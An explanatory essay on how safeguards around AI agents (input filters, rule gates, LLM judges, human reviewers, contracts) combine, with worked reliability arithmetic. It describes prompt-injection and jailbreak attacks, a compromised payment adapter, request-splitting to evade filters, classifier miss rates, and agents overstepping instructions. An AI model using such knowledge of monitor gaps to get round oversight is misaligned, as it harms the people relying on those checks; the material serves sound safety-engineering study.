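# Building reliable AI systems from separately tested components

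## Components, guarantees and how failure rates combine

Most AI products that act on a user's behalf combine a language model with other software and, at some points, with people. Filters screen what reaches the model, fixed rules limit what it may do, and a second model or a person checks some of its decisions. Different teams, and often different companies, build these parts and test them one at a time. A component is any such part that has a defined input and output and can be built, tested and replaced separately. Composition means both joining components into a system and inferring the system's properties from those of its components.

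Whoever deploys an AI system wants to know how often the whole system will do harm, but most of the available measurements are of its components. The hard part is inferring the system's reliability from those measurements. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems built from several AI agents, examines whether test evidence on components can yield "a system-level reliability claim that agrees with the system's observed behavior". Part of the answer is arithmetic that reliability engineers have used since the Second World War, and the rest depends on how AI components fail in practice.

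### An agent that pays bills

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a system that uses tools to gather context and to take actions, choosing among them as the work proceeds. Imagine one in a company's accounts department, where it reads invoices, pays suppliers and edits files on a shared drive. It has six components:

- An input filter scans incoming emails and documents for planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.
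- A language model reads the material and proposes an action, such as a payment or a deletion.
- A rule-based gate compares the proposal with fixed limits.
- An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to rule on another system's output or proposed action, decides whether the proposal fits the task.
- A human reviewer decides the cases that the gate or the judge passes up.
- A log records every proposal, verdict and payment.

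All of these except the language model are safeguards, meaning components meant to check, limit or record what the rest of the system does.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a rule layer, one or more LLM judges and sometimes a human reviewer as a common arrangement for agents with access to tools. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a similar one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans what the agent reads, a fixed list lets harmless tools through, and a model-based classifier allows or refuses the remaining actions. After three consecutive refusals, or twenty in a session, the software stops and hands the decision to the user.

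*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) gives an example of a gate in a payment system that caps single transactions at $500,000 and allows international transfers only to approved countries. When an agent requests $2.3 million for an unapproved country, the policy engine rejects the request, logs it and sends it to a person.

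### What makes a component separable

Kang and colleagues count part of a system as a separable component only if it has a declared interface, no shared state or hidden channels, its own version number, and tests that run it both alone and inside the assembled workflow. The accounts agent's judge meets this standard if it receives the task and the proposed payment in a fixed format, returns a verdict, and keeps no memory that the language model can alter. Anthropic narrowed the interface further in Claude Code by removing the agent's own prose from the classifier's input, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action.

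Hidden dependence between components is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a company's system that searched a document store and passed the results to a language model. The search depended on documents and queries being encoded the same way, but no interface declared this. A scheduled job re-indexed the documents with a new embedding model (the model that turns text into numbers for searching), and nobody updated the component that encoded the queries. The average similarity between queries and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. For nine days, until a user complained, the search component still returned documents and the language model still wrote fluent answers from them.

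Builders accept the discipline because it lets specialists work on different components at once and lets a company replace its judge without rebuilding its gate. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, adds that boundaries between components confine faults and are natural places to put checks. In Paul and Nandy's six-component test system, giving each component its own memory, connections and request limits cut the share of concurrent requests affected by an injected fault from 78% to 28%.

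Testing also takes less work. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) ran several LLM judges over the same 921 tool calls, then used the stored verdicts to calculate how well pairs of judges would perform in sequence. This required each judge's verdict on each case, not just its overall score, because the result depends on which cases each judge got wrong.

### What a component test can establish

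Validating a component means measuring whether it meets a stated requirement, on cases that its builders did not use to tune it. Optimising a component means changing it to score better. Using the same cases for both can make the component look more reliable than it is. Yang studied a rule layer of 174 text patterns, whose developers had added a rule whenever a case in one test collection exposed a gap, and had kept that case in the collection. The rules missed 6.1% of the actions they should have blocked in that collection, and 52.9% in an outside collection from areas the rules had not been written for.

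A held-out test avoids the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to harden its classifier against and held back a second set. On the second set, the hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This result is evidence about the classifier but not about the system around it. A component can pass a sound validation and still add nothing to the system, as happened when Yang added an extra pack of rules to the rule layer. The pack lowered the layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on Yang's stricter definition of a miss, but it stopped no action that a panel of three LLM judges would have let through.

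A guarantee is a claim that a component or system has a specified property under specified conditions, either always or with a specified probability. The payment gate can have an absolute guarantee that no transfer above $500,000 goes out, whatever the invoice contains, provided the gate's code is correct and every payment passes through it. The judge can have only a probabilistic guarantee, such as that it misses 10% of harmful payments like those in its test set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) turns this difference into a rule that a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM judge's approval, and never the reverse.

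Fixed code is not an absolute guarantee of safety. Yang's rule layer gives the same verdict every time on the same text, but it still missed 13.4% of the harmful actions because harm does not always match a pattern. For example, a forged invoice for $4,000 passes a $500,000 limit. An absolute prohibition also gives only probabilistic protection if a model applies it. Anthropic lists "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, that its classifier is designed never to approve, but a model still decides whether a given action falls under one of them.

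Probabilistic guarantees also depend on the mix of cases. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Suppose the judge misses 2% of harmful domestic payments and 30% of harmful foreign ones. If 90% of harmful payments are domestic, its overall miss rate is 4.8%. If only half are domestic, the same judge's miss rate is 16%. For this reason, *More Agents, More Reliable?* weights failure probabilities by the expected share of each kind of request. It then extends the result over time, showing that a system that fails on a fraction θ of requests handles N requests without failure with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. At one failure in a thousand, the chance of handling a thousand payments without failure is about 37%.

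Counting misses requires deciding how to treat harmful actions that a judge refers to a human. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of 560 harmful actions instead of blocking them. Switching between counting those referrals as catches and counting them as misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right choice depends on whether there is a reviewer who would stop the action.

### When every step must succeed

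Paying an invoice takes many steps, among them reading the document, matching the supplier, checking the order and entering the amount. If one wrong step spoils the payment, the steps form what engineers call a series system, and its reliability is the product of the steps' reliabilities:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the formula, often called Lusser's law, to the German team that developed the V-1 missile. A chain of twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Raising the whole chain to 99% would require each step to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

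The product of the steps' success rates gives the chain's reliability when the steps fail independently, meaning that knowing one step failed does not change the probability that another did. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, a page in NIST's engineering handbook, states this assumption explicitly. For AI agents, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls it "routinely stated and rarely tested". In a chain, however, wrongly assuming independence causes only a limited error. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives bounds that hold however the failures are related. The chain is at most as reliable as its weakest step, and its failure rate is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. For the twenty steps, this puts the chain's reliability between 80% and 99%. The 82% calculated under independence is near the bottom of that range because failures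 that cluster in the same few invoices affect fewer invoices overall. The product and the bounds both assume that no later step repairs an earlier error.

Checking each step can recover much of the reliability lost over a long chain. Aksu shows that when a judge accepts a share β of correct results and a share α of wrong ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is correct by β/α. If a step is right 99% of the time (odds of 99 to 1) and the judge accepts 95% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones, the odds that an accepted result is right are about 940 to 1. If the agent retries each rejected step until the judge accepts it, a chain of twenty such steps comes out right about 98% of the time, compared with 82% without checking. This calculation assumes that each retry is independent and as likely to be right as the first attempt, and that the judge's two rates hold for the results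 this agent produces. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, it will accept more than 10% of the wrong results and the gain will be smaller. The judge will also reject at least one correct result in about 64% of such chains, so the agent will often repeat steps it had already done correctly.

### When harm needs every safeguard to miss

Safeguards applied to the same action form a stack, and harm gets through only if all of them miss it. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that all the safeguards miss. If their failures are independent, this rate is the product of the individual miss rates, so it falls quickly as safeguards are added. Yang uses this calculation to make the usual argument for stacking: a rule layer that misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%.

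Without independence the product is wrong, and for two safeguards the size of the error has an exact expression. Score each safeguard 1 on a harmful case that it misses and 0 on one that it catches. The joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ this gives the identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to defences around language models:

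joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the safeguards miss exactly the same cases. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate of two 10% safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
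| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.1, which many researchers would call weak, nearly doubles the rate that multiplication predicts. At 0.5, the second safeguard still removes 45% of what the first lets through, so correlation reduces the benefit of stacking but doesn't eliminate it, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out. They also note that the identity applies to two safeguards checking the same input. If the input filter rewrites an email before the judge receives it, the judge's miss rate on the original email no longer applies. The value of ρ varies between real pairs of safeguards. Yang found that the product of the miss rates was nearly right for the rule layer paired with a judge, but far too low for pairs of LLM judges.

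The formula can be applied to published counts from a study of human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, so both missed 110, a joint miss rate of 10.4%. Multiplying the separate miss rates, 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the classifier, would have predicted 9.5%. The formula gives a ρ of about 0.09.

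That correlation is further from independence than it looks, because two safeguards with such unequal miss rates cannot reach a correlation of 1. The maximum here is about 0.14, and the observed value is over half of that. In any case, the reviewer adds little. Requiring approval from both would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, and perfect independence would have lowered it by one more percentage point. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful than an accountant protecting the company's money.

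### False alarms add up

A harmful action gets through only if every safeguard misses it, but one mistaken safeguard is enough to block a harmless action. If five safeguards each independently block 1% of harmless payments, together they block 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Correlation lowers this total, to 1% if all five block the same payments.

The figures in the sum may be too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled seven safeguards around a language model and set four of them to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. Combining the false alarms they measured for each safeguard on its own test prompts gave an estimated refusal rate of 60% for harmless requests, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

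Builders can instead block an action only when two checks both flag it. Anthropic's classifier works this way, with a fast first stage that errs toward blocking and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags. The second stage reduced false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Combining checks in either way lowers one error rate and raises the other.

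Low false alarm rates are especially important because harmful actions are usually rare. On one of Ge's benchmarks, the model GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, caught 93.0% of attacks and blocked 3.2% of harmless calls. If one call in a hundred were an attack, only about 23% of the calls it blocked would be attacks. In the accounts department, the human reviewer would spend most of the day releasing legitimate payments. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The reviewer's miss rate therefore depends partly on how many cases the other components send up, and a test of the reviewer alone would not show this.

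### Four views

Engineers and researchers hold four different views on how to make a system built from separately tested components reliable. Some would give each component a contract, which guarantees certain behavior as long as a stated assumption about the component's surroundings holds. If the contracts fit together, a claim about the whole system follows from them. Others would layer imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses, expecting that enough of them will make it acceptably rare for every safeguard to miss the same problem. A third group would rely on one small component that limits what the rest of the system can do and is simple enough to verify completely. A fourth group holds that safety is a property of the assembled system in its setting, and that only tests of the whole system can establish it.

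The case for layering depends on whether safeguards fail independently and, if they don't, on how much anyone can still certify from component tests. The case for a small verified component depends on how much of the harm a simple rule can describe. Contracts are useful only if their assumptions hold when the components work together and after each update, and advocates of whole-system testing doubt that they do. The four camps also disagree about whether improving one component reliably improves the system, and about how much weight an auditor should give to a component's test results.

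## The view that contracts between components can carry guarantees

Formal-methods researchers prove properties of hardware and software mathematically. Many think evidence about components can support a claim about the system, provided each component has a contract stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Bhardwaj and colleagues trace the idea to Design by Contract, a programming method from the 1980s in which the conditions that hold when one routine finishes are those the next routine needs to start.

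Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, applied contracts to systems that contain neural networks. The simplest assume-guarantee rule involves a component M₁, the rest of the system M₂, an assumption A and a desired property P:

if M₁ ⊨ A → P and M₂ ⊨ A, then M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∥ means "running together with". In words, if M₁ ensures P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A, then M₁ and M₂ together ensure P. Nobody has to analyse the combined system to reach this conclusion.

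Contracts matter most for systems too large to analyse whole. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, and no tool can check a car's behaviour on all of them. Contracts let engineers check a controller and a network separately, each with tools made for it. They also limit the work after an update, because a new component that assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less can replace it without invalidating the argument about the rest of the system.

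Components often depend on each other in a circle. A camera system may be accurate only below a certain speed, while the controller keeps the vehicle below that speed only if the camera system is accurate. Each contract then assumes the other, and the simple rule proves nothing. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that sound rules for such cases use induction, for example over time, by showing that if both contracts have held so far, both hold at the next step.

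### A red light and a braking controller

Păsăreanu and colleagues work through a car that must stop at a red light. A neural network labels the light from a camera image, and a braking system acts on the label. The desired property P is that whenever the light is red, the car's speed reaches zero within three seconds. (They leave out the distance to the light for simplicity.)

The contract for the braking system and vehicle requires the speed to reach zero within three seconds whenever the label is "red". It doesn't involve images, so engineers can check it with ordinary methods. The network's contract must guarantee the remaining step, that a red light gets the label "red". This is much harder to establish, because a tiny alteration to an image can change the label.

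They solve this by proving the link only where they can. They group training images that share a label into tight clusters, draw a region around each cluster, and use a solver to check whether the network gives every possible input in the region the same label. The network's contract consists of the regions that pass.

They tried this on networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which turn five measurements, such as the distance and angle of an intruder, into steering advice. They proved 177 regions of inputs safe. In 125 of them the network never gives wrong advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular kind of wrong advice. They also found inputs for which a network advised a strong right turn when no turn was necessary.

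If an image falls outside every proved region, the two contracts together don't establish whether the car will stop. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore call for guards that detect such inputs during operation and switch to a fail-safe action. A network with five inputs is far easier to cover with proved regions than one that processes camera images.

### Combining proofs, tests and warranties

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) accepts weaker evidence where proof is infeasible. Engineers can support each contract with a machine-checked proof, simulation, or a stated assumption such as a manufacturer's warranty. The tool then computes what the contracts imply for the whole system and produces a safety case, a structured argument that shows which evidence supports which claim.

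Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer warrants its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does the same if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a learned camera system, has no warranty. The perception component reports the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate too, however wrong the camera is. They proved this, so they could skip testing in the 35% of simulated conditions where both warranties apply and use the whole testing budget on the rest. They also proved that the controller brakes fully when the reported distance is too short. They assumed that the brakes perform as specified at least 99% of the time.

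Eight hours of simulation, combined with the sensor warranties, were enough to conclude that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Without the warranties, the same testing time supported a lower bound of only 91.55%.

The published test counts make this improvement hard to interpret. Both analyses estimate how often the same perception component is accurate, but the estimates are 93.9% without the warranties and 96.4% with them, a difference too large to be due to chance. That difference accounts for most of the three-point improvement. The two runs may have sampled different conditions, or the simulated sensors may sometimes have broken their warranties, so that the assumption hid real failures.

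The second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, gives clearer evidence because neither analysis found a failure. When n independent tests all pass, the success rate is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. Whole-system testing ran 1,752 flights in eight hours, which gives a lower bound of 99.61%. With contracts, Vin and colleagues simulated 1,738 flights in difficult conditions and counted another 1,980 as passes because their proof covered them, which raises the bound to 99.81%. The contracts therefore roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%. Both results apply only to the simulated drone, and the proof depends on warranties that Vin and colleagues assumed.

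Writing contracts and proofs used to be slow work for specialists, but AI is making it faster. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time, whereas the coding agent Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean verified both sets and would have rejected any error in the agent's proofs. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for ordinary software. Language-model agents direct a conventional checker that treats each function's contract as an obligation, and the system revises a contract when a reported violation turns out to be unrealistic. The system found confirmed defects in heavily tested code.

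### When contracts hold only most of the time

A contract for a learned component usually has only a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose two contracts fail on shares ε₁ and ε₂ of the system's runs. The share of runs in which at least one fails is largest when the failures never coincide, and then it is ε₁ + ε₂. Therefore:

P(both contracts hold) ≥ 1 − ε₁ − ε₂

The same reasoning bounds the failure rate of a chain of steps, and it does not require failures to be independent. In the braking example, perception was accurate in at least 95.59% of runs, and subtracting one percentage point for the brakes gives 94.59%. Vin and colleagues do require the pieces of evidence to be independent, which lets them multiply the two confidence levels of 99.9% to get 99.8%.

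The bound weakens as the number of components grows. If two contracts each hold 99% of the time, both hold together at least 98% of the time. With a hundred such contracts, the lower bound on how often they all hold together is zero.

A more serious difficulty is that ε₁ and ε₂ must be failure rates in runs of the assembled system. Component tests rarely provide these, because engineers often test a component before the others exist and have to make up its inputs. Suppose a braking controller breaks its contract in 0.1% of runs with smooth distance readings and in 20% of runs where the readings fluctuate within the permitted error. If 1% of the test runs have fluctuating readings, the measured failure rate is 0.3%. If the real perception component produces fluctuating readings in 25% of runs, the failure rate in the car is 5.1%. The bound calculated from the component test was too low, even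 though the readings stayed within the permitted error and neither component changed.

Engineers can avoid this by proving the contract, since a proof covers every input that meets the assumption, however often it occurs. They can also tighten the assumption to require smooth readings, but then the perception component has to guarantee them. If neither is possible, they can measure the controller's failures on recordings from the assembled system. They then have to measure the controller again whenever they replace the perception component, which removes part of the appeal of contracts.

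Good records at least show which evidence a change affects. The method in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) links each proof to the conditions it relies on. If a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can follow the links to the contracts that depend on the old policy.

### Contracts for language-model agents

A language model may break a minor rule and then correct itself, so a contract that failed at the first slip would be of little use. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore separates hard constraints, which the agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break briefly. A contract lists preconditions, constraints on behaviour, limits on authority, and recovery actions for broken soft constraints. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if, given the preconditions, two statements hold over a session:

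- With probability at least p, the agent meets every hard constraint at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that the agent meets falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

δ is the tolerated deviation and k is the time limit for recovery. For the accounts agent, a hard constraint might be never to pay an unapproved supplier, and a soft one might be to record a reason for each payment. With ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may have one broken at any time, but if it breaks two, it has three steps to recover.

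In 1,980 sessions with seven models, monitoring under these contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. An agent without a contract has nothing to compare its behaviour with, so this result is better evidence that the monitoring works than that the contracts improve behaviour.

Bhardwaj and colleagues restate the conditions under which two such agents can work in sequence. The first agent's output must have a type that the second accepts, and must meet the second's preconditions. The first agent must not be allowed to do anything that the second agent's rules prohibit. If the first agent breaks a soft constraint and recovers, the result must still be acceptable to the second. The original work also assumed that the agents' successes were independent, given a valid handoff, so that their probabilities could be multiplied. The additive bound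 doesn't need that assumption, and it is only slightly weaker when failures are rare. If each agent and the handoff succeed 95% of the time, multiplication gives 85.7% and the additive bound gives 85%.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies contracts to an agent's tool calls, the commands through which it acts on other software. The paper's system, ContrAgent, checks each proposed call against the calls before it. One contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42, so ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even after approval. Because ContrAgent keeps a history of calls, it can also limit a session to two transfers, which a check that looks at each call alone cannot do. Each contract also states an assumption about what the agent does not control, such as that the policy service returns valid authorisations. This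 lets an operator tell an agent's error from a failure in its environment.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, with written procedures that permit some requests and forbid others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
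| LLM judge on every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This supports the claim that a guarantee enforced by fixed code can still hold when the model changes, although the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks (68%). The contracts came from the same written procedures that define the correct answers, so the test measures how well ContrAgent enforces existing written rules. It also provides little evidence about composition, because each contract covered a single agent. Xiao and colleagues call their work a first step toward combining contracts across agents.

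### Contracts between safeguards

A system's safeguards can each work correctly and still miss a failure that occurs between them. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a policy gateway that approves a payment to a merchant listed under an alias. An adapter is then supposed to replace the alias with the merchant's bank account number, but the adapter has been compromised and inserts the attacker's account number instead. The signature is valid, the operation is still a permitted payment, and the final permit matches the action exactly. None of the safeguards checks that the account belongs to the approved merchant.

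Zheng and Yang's contracts add two items to the usual assumptions and guarantees: the fields that a component must leave unchanged, and the changes it may make if it supplies independent evidence. In the payment example, the adapter needs a signed record from a trusted directory linking the alias to the account. They prove that the following conditions, taken together, give every protected action a verifiable chain of authorisation:

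- The chain starts from an authenticated grant of authority.
- Earlier guarantees satisfy each component's assumptions.
- Every change to a security-relevant field has valid evidence behind it.
- No component increases its own authority or removes a warning label from untrusted data.
- The final permit describes exactly the action that takes place.
- The last component checks, immediately before acting, that the permit is still valid and unused.
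- Every route to the action passes through such a check.

Zheng and Yang tested their implementation on 2,560 simulated attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in four fields of work. None caused a harmful action, and all 700 legitimate tasks went through. The best incomplete arrangement, a policy gateway followed by a permit for the exact final action, let 65.6% of the attacks succeed because nothing checked the step between the two. When they removed the requirement that every route pass through a check, 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and field became exploitable again.

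The test shows that the code does what the theorem requires and that plausible partial versions do not. These percentages are not estimates of real-world risk, because the test used no language model and Zheng and Yang designed the faults to break the conditions that their software enforces.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose contracts for a whole agent in three layers, ordered by when the information each layer needs becomes available. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot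 may act in the current conditions, and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls the robot's movement, for instance by stopping it when a resident enters the corridor.

If each layer meets its guarantee 99% of the time, the additive bound gives at least 97% for all three. Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula:

P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given the user layer did) × P(functional layer holds, given both did)

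The last two factors are rates on cases that the earlier layers have already handled, so they must be measured on realistic inputs. This is difficult because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, while standard statistical bounds assume independent samples. The measurements must also be repeated for each new model. The proposal is a position paper with illustrative numbers and no experiment. Its argument that fewer than three layers cannot work is also weaker than it sounds, because Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that checks at all three stages as three layers.

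### Can anyone specify "harmless"?

Whether a light is red does not depend on whether the network recognises it, but people also want AI systems to be helpful and harmless, and nobody has written either property as a condition that a solver can check. Critics conclude that contracts cannot cover what matters most. Păsăreanu and colleagues conceded part of this in 2018, writing that researchers had no agreed formal definition of correctness even for learned components such as image classifiers.

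Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) reply in *Specifications* that ambiguity is a matter of degree and that engineers can reduce it. They distinguish a description of what a task should achieve from one of how to verify the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can substitute an answer back into the equation, while "Will AGI happen by 2027?" provides neither. Many tasks fall in between, and a system can make them clearer by asking a question or stating its assumptions. For example, an agent asked for the travel time from Venice to Paris can check whether the user means the cities in California and Texas.

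This reply works for some of the known failures they list, but not all. A minimum price would have stopped a car dealer's chatbot from agreeing to sell a car for $1, and a search of a case database would have exposed the invented citations in a brief that a lawyer filed. For harmful medical advice, they suggest specifying the rules for "safe" health advice, but writing those rules is the original problem.

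*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) offers a way to specify tasks with many good answers. Its contracts define a class of acceptable outcomes, including a justified refusal to answer or a referral to a person, and specify a procedure for grading the agent's run. Someone still has to supply that procedure, and if it is an LLM judge, the contract is only as reliable as the judge.

Other researchers leave "harmless" undefined and specify only what an agent may do. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets limits on resources and time, with conservation laws for agents that delegate work to others. Software can check a budget without evaluating whether the work was useful. ContrAgent and CONTINUITY take the same approach to refunds, recipients and permits.

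Xiao and colleagues tested this strategy by replaying recorded attacks that used text planted in emails and web pages to try to redirect an agent. Across 22 models, ContrAgent cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, using the benchmark's own information about which recipients were legitimate. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks, for example, only changed what the agent told the user. In the other 18%, every value in the harmful call was legitimate.

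Even written procedures were hard to cover completely with contracts. The contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded customer-service runs that broke the rules. Giving ContrAgent perfect knowledge of the most influential fact raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts. Zheng and Yang state a related limit of their own system: "Integrity is not semantic correctness." If a trusted component misreads an invoice, every later safeguard will preserve the mistake.

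The objection therefore holds against any contract meant to guarantee helpful or harmless answers, but not against contracts about actions, which can rule out unapproved refunds or payments to unlisted accounts whatever the model writes. The value of these contracts depends on how much of the possible harm can only happen through such actions. That may be most of the harm for an agent that pays bills, but it is very little for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

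### What would settle it

The disagreement comes down to quantities that researchers could measure. Let g be the share of runs that cause harm even though every contract holds. Every harmful run either breaks a contract or belongs to this group, so:

P(harm) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ + g

Advocates of contracts expect that engineers can make g small and estimate the other terms mostly from evidence about individual components. Critics expect g to be large or the component evidence to be misleading. If contract failures add up to 0.5% but g is 3%, improving the components will hardly help.

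In a fair test, researchers would fix the contracts in advance, estimate each failure rate from component tests alone, and then run the assembled system on new tasks. People who had not seen the contracts would decide which runs were harmful. The researchers would then replace one component with another that meets the same contract and repeat the runs without retesting the other components. ScenicProver's examples are simulations with assumed warranties, and CONTINUITY's tests involve no language model. The quarter that ContrAgent missed comes closest to a measurement of g, but it is a share of rule-breaking runs under known procedures. If the predicted bound held before and after the replacement, and g stayed small, engineers would have good reason to rely on contracts for systems of that kind. But if most of the harm came from runs in which every contract held, they would still need to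 test the whole system.

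## The view that many imperfect safeguards add up to a reliable system

Contracts do not cover harm that nobody managed to specify. Engineers who favour layering expect gaps like this in every specification and safeguard, so they stack safeguards that fail in different circumstances. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. Nuclear plant operators, for example, try to prevent faults but also monitor for them and prepare emergency responses. In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

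### Why not one good technique?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast defence in depth with the search for a single technique dependable enough to make AI safe by itself. They doubt such a technique exists. Developers have worked hard to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, but some still work. Every technique also depends on programmers and hardware, and both can fail. Preventing a catastrophe requires a far lower failure rate than any known technique offers.

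Several mediocre techniques could together make a system highly reliable. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. A single technique that fails 1% of the time fails a tenth as often as any one of them, but a hundred million times as often as all ten together.

On this view, a safeguard's value depends on how much it catches that the others miss. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and its developer can add either a second filter or a monitor. The second filter misses only 5%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first filter's. The monitor misses 20%, independently of the filter. Adding the second filter lowers the joint miss rate to 3.8%, while adding the monitor lowers it to 2%. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures differ from those of existing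 techniques, even if an alternative fails less often.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, gives evidence that single safeguards are insufficient. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Users can also split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. For example, a car thief can ask in one conversation how to reach an ignition switch and in another which wires start the engine. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would probably allow both requests, but a monitor that tracks a user's requests across conversations might connect them.

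The report's example of layering is a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs and a separate content monitor. It compares this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. Some layers can be outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials for a biological weapon. According to the report, layering should help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less with risks that spread across society.

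Developers have largely adopted this view. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring. Dung and Mai point to Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its technical safety work, which invokes defence in depth against misuse, and to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which lists it as a core principle. The 2026 report defines the layers as independent, but independence is a design goal. The report also notes that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited.

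### How layering saves testing

Layering is also attractive because it seems to make very low failure rates easy to demonstrate. As with the simulated drone flights, a series of tests with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the bound after n such tests is about 3/n. If the failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

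Suppose two safeguards each stop all of 300 harmful test cases. Each then has a miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, and if their failures are independent, their joint miss rate is below 0.01%. Establishing the same bound by testing the two safeguards together would take about 30,000 cases. Multiplying the two 95% bounds does not weaken the conclusion. For the joint rate to exceed 0.01%, the two miss rates would have to average more than 1%, and the chance of no misses in all 600 tests would then be less than 0.25%.

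The saving grows as the target becomes stricter:

| Target joint miss rate | Clean tests of the whole stack | Clean tests of two safeguards, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 60 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 600 |
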